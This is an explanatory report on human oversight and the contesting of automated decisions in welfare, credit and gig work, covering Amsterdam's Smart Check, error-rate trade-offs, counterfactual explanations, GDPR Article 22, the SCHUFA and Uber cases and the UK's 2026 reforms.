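# Contesting and reviewing automated decisions in high-stakes settings

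## Where people can enter an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person or target that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data. Public agencies use these systems to decide who qualifies for benefits, lenders use them to approve credit, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Some systems learn patterns from past cases, while others apply fixed rules written by a programmer and use no artificial intelligence. Either kind can be wrong about someone, who may then lose an income or a job. The usual safeguard is to give people some part in the process.

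Human oversight takes many forms. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. How well oversight works depends largely on where in the process the person is placed and what they have the power to change.

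### From data to action

Smart Check, a system that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications in 2023 and then abandoned, shows the usual sequence. For each application, the system took in 15 data points. The city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, mentions the applicant's address and housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. Smart Check used the data to compute a risk score, an estimate of whether the application merited investigation. Applications that scored above a threshold of 0.56 went to the city's enforcement department, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model.

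After the system flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another carried out the investigation, and an employee of a different department decided on the benefit. The flag itself still had consequences, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

Most automated decisions turn data into a score, compare the score with a threshold and act on the result, but the number of people involved varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Amsterdam, the score was a prediction and the flag was a recommendation. An official then made the decision, and the payment or refusal executed it. An agency could instead send the refusal letter automatically as soon as a score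 crosses the threshold, so that no one reviews the prediction before the letter goes out.

### Four points of entry

**Setting the rule.** Before the system handles its first case, someone chooses the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of administrative law across several countries, describes this as discretion moving to an earlier stage. A hospital that automates its waiting list must decide once, for all patients, how to weigh age against severity of illness, which a doctor or official used to do case by case. Affected people can take part in these choices. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a 15-member council of benefit recipients and advocates got the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. The council still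 wanted the project stopped, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

**Reviewing a case before the decision takes effect.** In human review, a person with the power to change an automated decision examines it. Prior review is human review that happens before the decision takes effect. The enforcement employee who checked each Smart Check flag did prior review of the decision to investigate. EDPS considers oversight potentially most consequential at this stage, because the operator can still stop a harmful output. The known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. To counter it, Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained its staff.

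A person **monitoring a running system** watches how it behaves over many cases and can halt or alter it. Amsterdam's first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city changed the weights of cases in the training data, and in tests the gap largely disappeared. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias reversed in the live pilot, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the system in November 2023. An employee checking one file at a time could hardly have seen these problems, because they appear only across many files.

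**Hearing an appeal.** An appeal is human review that an affected person starts after the decision. Ferrari Zumbini found no country in her comparison that exempts automated decisions from the ordinary routes of challenge, but she adds that an applicant who cannot see how a system reached its result may not know what to argue. Appeals also come late. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief on American unemployment insurance, points out that a laid-off worker whose claim the agency wrongly refused must still pay rent while waiting, even if the appeal later succeeds.

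### In, on and over the loop

Much of the literature describes these roles with the metaphor of a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, it meant an operator who prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, people whose feedback is used to train the model. The phrase therefore already had several meanings when it entered public policy.

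Darapaneni and colleagues set out a common convention:

- A person **in the loop** approves each decision.
- A person **on the loop** watches the system work and steps in on exceptions.
- A person **over the loop** sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

Prior review therefore puts people in the loop, live monitoring puts them on the loop, and rule-setting and periodic audits (tests of a whole system's errors across many cases) put them over the loop. Appeals have no obvious place in this scheme because it describes people an organisation has stationed around its own system, and an appellant comes from outside the organisation.

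The terms for human oversight have no settled usage. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance for companies from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, a supervisory role in which a person can take control. It adds "out of the loop" for systems that nobody can override, and recommends choosing among the arrangements mainly by the probability and severity of harm. One of its examples is Grab, a ride-hailing company that allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. That is too many for staff to review individually, and a poor allocation seldom hurts anyone. Staff can review benefit refusals individually, however, and a wrong refusal often harms the applicant.

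*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person's role by whether the system would still produce a decision without them. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop. If it would, and the person could only have stopped or changed the result, they are on the loop. The two arrangements can look alike on an organisation chart. Suppose one agency's system issues a denial only once an official approves it, and another's issues the denial unless an official objects within an hour. When the official is off sick, the first agency issues no denials, while the second issues every denial its system produces.

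The same person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Its emergency braking is too fast for any intervention, so the driver can influence it only beforehand, by adjusting the settings.

None of these labels guarantees that the person does anything useful. An official who signs 300 denials a day without reading them is still a gate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole "human in the loop" metaphor for this reason, arguing that the phrase now works much as greenwashing does, making a system look as good as possible while hiding what the person does. The criticism is fair when the phrase is used alone, but it has less force once someone specifies which decision the person can change, when, and with what information.

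### Two kinds of error

A system that sorts people into two groups can make two kinds of error. For Smart Check, a false positive was flagging an application that did not warrant investigation, and a false negative was failing to flag one that did. For a system that denies claims it finds ineligible, a false positive is denying an eligible claim, and a false negative is paying an ineligible one.

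Changing the threshold trades false positives against false negatives without making the model better at telling cases apart. If Amsterdam had raised its threshold above 0.56, the system would have flagged fewer people, with fewer false positives but more false negatives. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low during the pilot. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the city's benefit population.

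An error rate also depends on whom one counts. The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports, describe the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
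| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was far more likely to get a flag. Both statements are true of the same model, and the cause is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group whose applications warrant investigation, FPR the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate, and FNR the false negative rate (the share of applications warranting investigation that the model misses). By definition,

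FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR).

Based on the table, *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When *p* differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same value on all three error rates, so somebody has to choose which disparity to accept. Amsterdam chose to equalise the burden of wrong flags on each group as a whole, which is the last row of the table. Reviewers of individual files cannot make that choice, because it is about the rule itself. The values of *p* are also uncertain, because they rest on labels from human investigators who may have been biased.

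### Five counts of ethical performance

Accuracy is only part of what people want from a decision about them. The ethical performance of a decision system is how it does on five counts:

- **Error rate:** how often the outcome is wrong, in either direction.
- **Who bears the errors:** whether they fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
- **Fair procedure:** whether the person gets reasons, a chance to be heard and the steps that the rules require.
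- **Accountability:** whether an identifiable person or body must explain the decision and answer for it.
- **Remedy:** whether someone puts a wrong decision right, and how soon.

An automated system can have careful procedures and still produce poor results. Smart Check's model was designed to let staff see which data led to a flag, the system had an entry in a public register, and three employees were involved between the flag and the final decision. In the pilot, it still failed to pick out the right applications. In California's unemployment insurance, by contrast, most outcomes were correct despite procedural errors. O'Rourke reports that in 2023, 97.45% of the state's denials for insufficient past earnings contained some error, but only 25.58% of these denials were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits. In nearly three quarters of the faulty denials, the outcome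 was right but the state had mishandled a legally required procedure for counting more recent wages.

Human decision-makers should be judged by the same standard as models. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, roughly the opposite of the first model's bias. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to an official's figures cited by the Pulitzer Center.

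### A benefits agency with 2,000 wrong denials

Suppose that a benefits agency's system denies 10,000 claims, and that 2,000 of those denials are wrong. The numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic. In American unemployment insurance, between 9% and 19% of all denials over the past ten years were improper, according to O’Rourke, and for denials over past earnings in 2023 Georgia's rate reached 34.81%. (These figures cover denials by staff and software alike, so they cannot show whether automation makes matters better or worse.)

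Each point of entry affects the 2,000 wrongly denied people differently. Reviewing all 10,000 denials before they are issued, at fifteen minutes a file, would take 2,500 hours. Four fifths of that time would go to correct denials, and a careless reviewer might reverse some of them. Monitoring takes less time because it needs only a sample. The US Department of Labor measures errors by reinvestigating a random sample of at least 150 denials of each type in each state every year. A sample of 150 from the agency's 10,000 would turn up about 30 wrong denials, enough to place the true rate between roughly 14% and 26%, but about 1,970 people would remain without their money until the agency acted on the finding. Changing the rule could correct hundreds of errors at once if they share a cause, but it could also create new ones, as Amsterdam's reweighting did. Appeals add work for the agency only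 when someone appeals, and they leave errors in all other cases uncorrected.

Reversing every denial would remove all 2,000 errors, but it would also mean paying 8,000 people who do not qualify. The question is therefore which kinds of human involvement reduce the wrong denials, how much staff time and delay they add, and how many new mistakes they cause. It also matters what else they achieve for the people concerned, who may want reasons and someone to answer for the decision even when the outcome stays the same.

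## What it means to contest a decision

A decision system is contestable if a person affected by a decision can challenge it as wrong and have it reconsidered. The decision does not have to be wrong, so a claimant whom an agency correctly refused can still contest the refusal, though the challenge will fail. The system only has to allow the challenge and send the case to someone who can change the result.

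### Competing definitions

Beyond that core, definitions differ. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its draft AI principles, which included a call for an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm. Some respondents valued contestability for its own sake, while others saw it as a means to fairness or accountability. Most pictured an appeal to a human reviewer after the decision, much like existing appeals against decisions by human officials.

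Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, wants contestability to be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. In a passage that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes, Almada says that users and third parties must at least have an effective way to seek human intervention in a given decision. Almada would also let people dispute design choices before the system makes any decisions, as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients did when it argued over Smart Check's variables.

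Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual legal right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure, alongside regulation of whole systems. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their classification of such rights along two axes. One axis runs from rules, which fix deadlines and formalities in advance, to standards, which grant the right and leave the details for later. The other separates substantive schemes, which include grounds for a challenge, from procedural ones, which set out only the process. If the law sets only a standard, the organisation that made the decision may end up designing the procedure for challenging it.

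Huang and Grote (2026) give the narrowest account in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it corrected or rerun. For simplicity, they consider only fully automated decisions about individuals. They contrast this with the account of Alfrink and colleagues, who treat contestability as a safeguard against bad automated decision-making in general and extend it from the first business plan to monitoring after launch. Huang and Grote object that experts have to answer whether an organisation should use a model at all, that this question concerns everyone it affects, and that someone disputing a single refusal needs different information.

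### Explanation, recourse and complaint

Contesting a decision means challenging whether it was correct, which takes more than an explanation of the reasons for it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She may understand the decision but cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, whereas the affected person directs the inquiry when she contests a decision. Explanations are still useful because it is hard to dispute a decision without knowing its grounds.

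Recourse means the steps by which a person could obtain a better outcome from a decision accepted as correct. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, illustrate it with an imaginary university that admits applicants on their SAT score (an American admissions test) and their grade average (GPA) whenever

0.5 × (SAT / 1500) + 0.5 × (GPA / 3) ≥ 1.

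A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 gets only 0.9, which is too low for admission. She could get in by raising her SAT score to 1500 or her GPA to 3.6, and telling her so gives her recourse. But if she did score 1500 and a clerk typed 1200, advice to retake the test would be useless because she needs the error corrected.

Philosophers value recourse because it lets people plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, a car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. They use "recourse" broadly enough to include the reversal of mistaken decisions, but most computer scientists use it in the narrower sense adopted here. Recourse in this sense requires different information from contestation. Recourse advice should leave out race and age because people cannot change them, but someone alleging discrimination may need to ask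 about those features.

A person who contests a decision gives a reason for thinking it wrong, and the reviewer has to respond to that reason. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that contesting is more than general opposition to an outcome or getting a human to intervene. It also differs from complaining, since a complaint can be about anything, including a rude letter or a long wait, and an apology may settle it without changing the decision.

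### Triggering a review and overturning a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the grounds for contesting a decision. Information meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and it meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They base their account on the triggering standard, which requires only a serious possibility of error. For a loan refusal, a payslip that contradicts the income on file would meet the triggering standard. Whether it also meets the overturn standard depends on whether the corrected income clears the lender's threshold.

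The standard for opening a case determines who has to investigate. If a serious possibility of error is enough, the agency, which has the files and the model, must investigate. If the agency requires proof that the decision was wrong, claimants have to find errors in a system they cannot see. But a lower standard also means the agency reviews more decisions that were correct. At fifteen minutes a file, every 1,000 unfounded challenges would take the benefits agency 250 hours.

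### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider what should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision, judged by its own aims. Take a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let *x* be the true facts about the applicant, *p*(*x*) the true probability of repayment given those facts, and τ the lowest probability the bank will tolerate. The bank knows neither *y* nor *p*. It has a record of the facts, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes, and a model that produces an estimate, *p̂*. That gives three decisions to compare, where 1 means lending and 0 means refusing:

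- The **normatively correct** decision is *y* itself: lend to exactly those who would repay.
- The **epistemically correct** decision, *d*(*x*), is 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ and 0 otherwise. It is the best the bank could do with these facts and its chosen level of risk.
- The **actual** decision, *d̂*(*x̃*), is 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y*, and epistemically contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*). Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and refuses someone whose true chance is 70%, but who would have repaid. The refusal is normatively contestable because the person would have repaid, but it is not epistemically contestable, because the bank had accepted that its threshold would exclude some people who would repay. "Contestable" here means that a decision is wrong, whether or not anyone could show it, so a system can produce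 contestable decisions while giving people no way to contest them.

The paper adds two weaker notions. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would decide wrongly for some case very close to the applicant's, and the model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is off for some such case. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither notion gives much reason to reverse a particular decision.

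### What explanations can establish

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. Software usually looks for the smallest such change. If a tiny change would have turned a refusal into an approval, the applicant may object that two nearly identical people should get the same answer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when this intuition is right, the model must be wrong about one of the two people, though not necessarily about the applicant.

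In their counterexample, with one number slightly changed, each applicant has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the model correctly refuses the loan, since the true chance of repayment is only 20%. At 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52 and the model would approve the loan. The applicant is right that so small a difference should not matter, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26, where the true chance of repayment is still only 26%.

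Two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors, have the same weakness. LIME estimates whether each feature pushes the model's output up or down near the person's own data. For an applicant at 0.6 in the same example, LIME would show that a higher *x* lowers the estimate, which is backwards, yet every decision within 0.1 of that applicant is correct. Anchors, which finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer, can reveal an error nearby without showing that this decision was wrong. All three methods might justify a closer look, but none meets the overturn standard by itself for the factual errors the paper studies.

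Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can do better:

- **Wrong data.** If the model is sound and the corrected facts would produce a different decision, the original decision was wrong. To show this, people need to see their record and run the model on other values.
- **Overruling evidence.** A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history that the detection software never considered. Decisions that make the best use of more evidence are wrong no more often, on average, than decisions that make the best use of less. In practice, the institution has no model of what the new evidence is worth, so the two sides often end up negotiating.
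- **Predictive multiplicity.** This is disagreement among models that are equally well supported and differ only in choices such as a random seed. If 60 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about that applicant, whichever answer is right.

The last of these seems weaker than the other two. The 40% figure describes a random pick and doesn't show whether refusal or approval is correct. It is a strong reason to have a person look at the file, but a much weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

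### Three refusals

**A wrong data entry.** Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose the limit is 40% and her true ratio is 30%, but a clerk has entered 50%. If she were told that she would have qualified with a ratio below 40%, she could spot the mistake by working out her own ratio. But the software might instead report that a smaller loan would have been approved, which is true but wouldn't help her find the error. Showing Aisha her record is a simpler and more reliable way to reveal it. Once she proves her true ratio, the bank reviews the decision, and if the rest of the rule is sound, rerunning the application with the correct figure settles the matter.

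A bank might tell two rejected applicants, "With $5,000 more income, you would have been accepted." The cut-off is $45,000. One applicant earns $40,000, while the other earns $45,000 but has a file that lists $40,000. The bank wrongly rejected only the second, but neither applicant can tell from the explanation whether their own rejection was a mistake. If the bank also disclosed the cut-off, the second applicant could compare it with a payslip. Without the cut-off, the explanation is useful to the first applicant as recourse, but it gives both applicants almost no basis for contesting the decision.

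An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can withhold embarrassing ones that might be more revealing. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The limit protects privacy, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive data, but it also restricts what people can find out. For example, a model might reject a non-white woman who would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only her race or only her gender were different. Testing two features therefore takes three questions, one for each feature and one for both together, and testing five in every combination takes 31.

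**A correctly applied but unlawful rule.** Suppose an agency refuses housing benefit to everyone under 25, although the statute sets no minimum age. A 23-year-old applies, the record is accurate, and the system applies the rule as written. The decision is correct under the formal definitions above because it matches the agency's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such challenges aside, though they acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds. They hold organisations to their own principles for practical reasons, because most disputes never reach a court and an organisation is more likely to give way to an argument it already accepts. But a definition of contestability should cover this refusal, because the decision is unlawful and the applicant should be able to have it reconsidered on that ground.

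A counterfactual explanation is very useful here. "If you had been 25, you would have received the benefit" identifies the unlawful ground, and together with the statute that is enough to overturn the refusal, although it is poor recourse because it only tells the applicant to wait two years. Other cases need more. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Contesting the rejections required showing that a better score would have got him an interview, and also that his illness had lowered the score and had little bearing on the work.

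The housing case also shows the difference between contesting an output and contesting a rule. Aisha disputes how the bank applied its rule to her and needs only a correction to her file, whereas the 23-year-old disputes the rule itself, which affects everyone under 25. An appeals officer who must follow agency policy cannot change that rule, so the challenge has to go to a court or someone with authority over the policy. The evidence may be in other people's cases or in the system's design, which are hard for one person to examine. Several submitters in the study by Lyons and colleagues asked for class actions, arguing that an AI system is more likely to affect people as members of a group than as individuals. A class action is also easier to afford than an individual lawsuit.

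Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that challenging a single decision can uncover systemic errors, so one successful appeal can lead to a change in the rule. But under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, some people got their debts overturned while the government kept using the system against others.

### What a person needs in order to contest

A right to contest, such as the one in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is of little use without six things:

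- **Notice** that there has been a decision and that there is a way to challenge it. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, many who appealed had received no instructions on how to begin.
- **Reasons** specific enough to dispute.
- **Evidence**, which means access to the recorded data and some way to test the result, as well as the chance to submit new facts.
- **A forum** that must hear the challenge, with known criteria for success.
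- **Time** to prepare a case before the deadline, and an answer soon enough to be of use.
- **A reviewer able to change the result**, or to set aside the rule where the rule is at fault.

Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on reasons and neglected evidence. In a collection of 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), while those with no access succeeded in one of 11 (9%). This gap does not show that access causes success. One researcher coded every case, the no-access group is very small, and people with strong claims may be more likely to get evidence in the first place. In borderline cases, the researcher also counted challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim, so some of the gap may reflect how precise the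 claims were.

In all six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithm but still lost, because Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from many claims, ruled out liability.

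## What the law counts as human involvement

Many legal rights over automated decisions depend on whether a person took a real part in them. If nobody did, the law classes the decision as solely automated, and the organisation may have to justify it, explain it and offer a way to contest it. Many of these duties do not apply if an employee was meaningfully involved. Organisations therefore have a reason to put an employee's name on every decision, and courts and regulators have had to work out when that employee is making the decision rather than just signing it.

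### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies under three conditions:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people or predict their behaviour.
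- The decision has legal effects for the person, such as the loss of a benefit, or affects them to a similar degree, as the refusal of a loan usually does.

The EU's Court of Justice reads the article's "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a general prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects the prohibition with human dignity, since it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

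An organisation may still make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency that wants to refuse claims automatically will therefore usually need a statute, while a bank may be able to rely on the contract. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

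The rule against solely automated decisions began in France with *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978). When a decision involved appraising someone's conduct, the act prohibited public bodies and companies from basing it solely on automatic processing of data about the person's profile or personality. Judges could not base such a ruling on a computer profile at all. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the prohibition on solely automated decisions to all member states, for systems that evaluated such things as work performance, creditworthiness or reliability. The GDPR's prohibition also covers systems that don't evaluate the person, but it still applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

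If the rule on "solely" automated decisions were read literally, an organisation could escape it by having anyone press a button. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines of 2018. Metikoš (2023) summarises their test in a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*: human involvement must be more than symbolic, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

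### When a score is the decision

It isn't always obvious which step is the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, recounts how in 2018 an applicant with a negative score asked the agency how it had reached the result. SCHUFA explained only the basic workings and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions.

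If that argument were right, nobody would owe the applicant a useful explanation. The bank does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which does know, would not have made a decision. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, relied on this gap. He argued that the score is itself the decision if it largely predetermines what the bank does and the bank's own step is a formality.

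The Court agreed in December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. De Cooman, who analyses the judgment, lists the difference between nominal and effective human oversight among the controversies around Article 22. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a flag that only starts an investigation, as in Amsterdam's Smart Check. SyRI, a Dutch government system, produced risk reports on possible welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that a report had no legal effect but significantly affected the subject's private life. The court struck down the legislation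 behind SyRI on privacy grounds and left open whether the reports were automated decisions under the GDPR.

### The explanation a person can demand

For solely automated decisions, the GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

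The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough, though this kind of counterfactual explanation may not reveal whether the refusal was a mistake. A company that invokes trade secrets has to show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

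This right covers only decisions that are solely automated, which leaves a large gap. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for adopting this narrow reading in 2023, pointing out that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

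### Drivers against Uber

The fullest test of human involvement so far comes from Uber's deactivation of drivers, which means closing their accounts so they can no longer get work through the app. Uber told the District Court of Amsterdam that its algorithm only flagged possible fraud and that employees in an operational risk team then decided. The drivers did not contest this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021), so the court accepted in 2021 that people made the decisions.

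On appeal, the drivers argued that nobody had meaningfully intervened. Four of them had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber defended, in which software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees had to examine facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to Biber, one pattern treated as suspicious was a driver cancelling several rides within a short time.

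The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that three of the four deactivations were solely automated, although Uber's process looked like prior review. It concluded that the employees' part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The deactivation notices were very general. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent.

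The fourth driver lost on whether his deactivation was solely automated. It was undisputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found that this made actual human intervention plausible enough. An interview is good evidence that a person took part, but it does not show that the interviewer judged the case correctly. The court's finding is therefore of little use for estimating how often such decisions are wrong.

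Companion judgments against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, dealt with automated processes such as setting fares, matching drivers with passengers and calculating fraud scores. The companies argued that explaining their algorithms would expose trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports that the court found withholding the information disproportionate, given how unexplained dismissals and penalties affect workers. Metikoš notes that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, which would still leave some details secret.

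Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the District Court found that it owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing useful about the profiling.

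### The fine of 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there. The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

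The authority found that Uber had made prohibited automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily, or permanently if the ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Even a temporary block was significant enough to qualify, since a blocked driver earns nothing from the platform.

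Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's position that its policies include human review and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also says that few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, a large part of the case. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

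Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The appeal may not do much to clarify how thorough a review has to be, because the authority found that nobody was involved at all. In 2023, by contrast, the dispute was over whether the employees involved had any influence. The class action described in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* could take the law further. It alleges that Uber also violates Article 22 when its system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The system makes these small decisions constantly, and involving a person in each one would hardly be practical.

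### The United Kingdom: automate first, review on request

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22 in its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Article 22A writes the token-review test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Under Article 22D, ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

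The larger change is that most solely automated decisions are now allowed. The law still restricts decisions that use sensitive data or rely on a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. In other cases, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention* in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Involvement means taking part while the decision is being made, and it determines whether the decision is solely automated. Intervention is a review that the affected person requests after a solely automated decision. British law now lets many organisations leave out prior review (involvement) as long as they offer an appeal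 (intervention).

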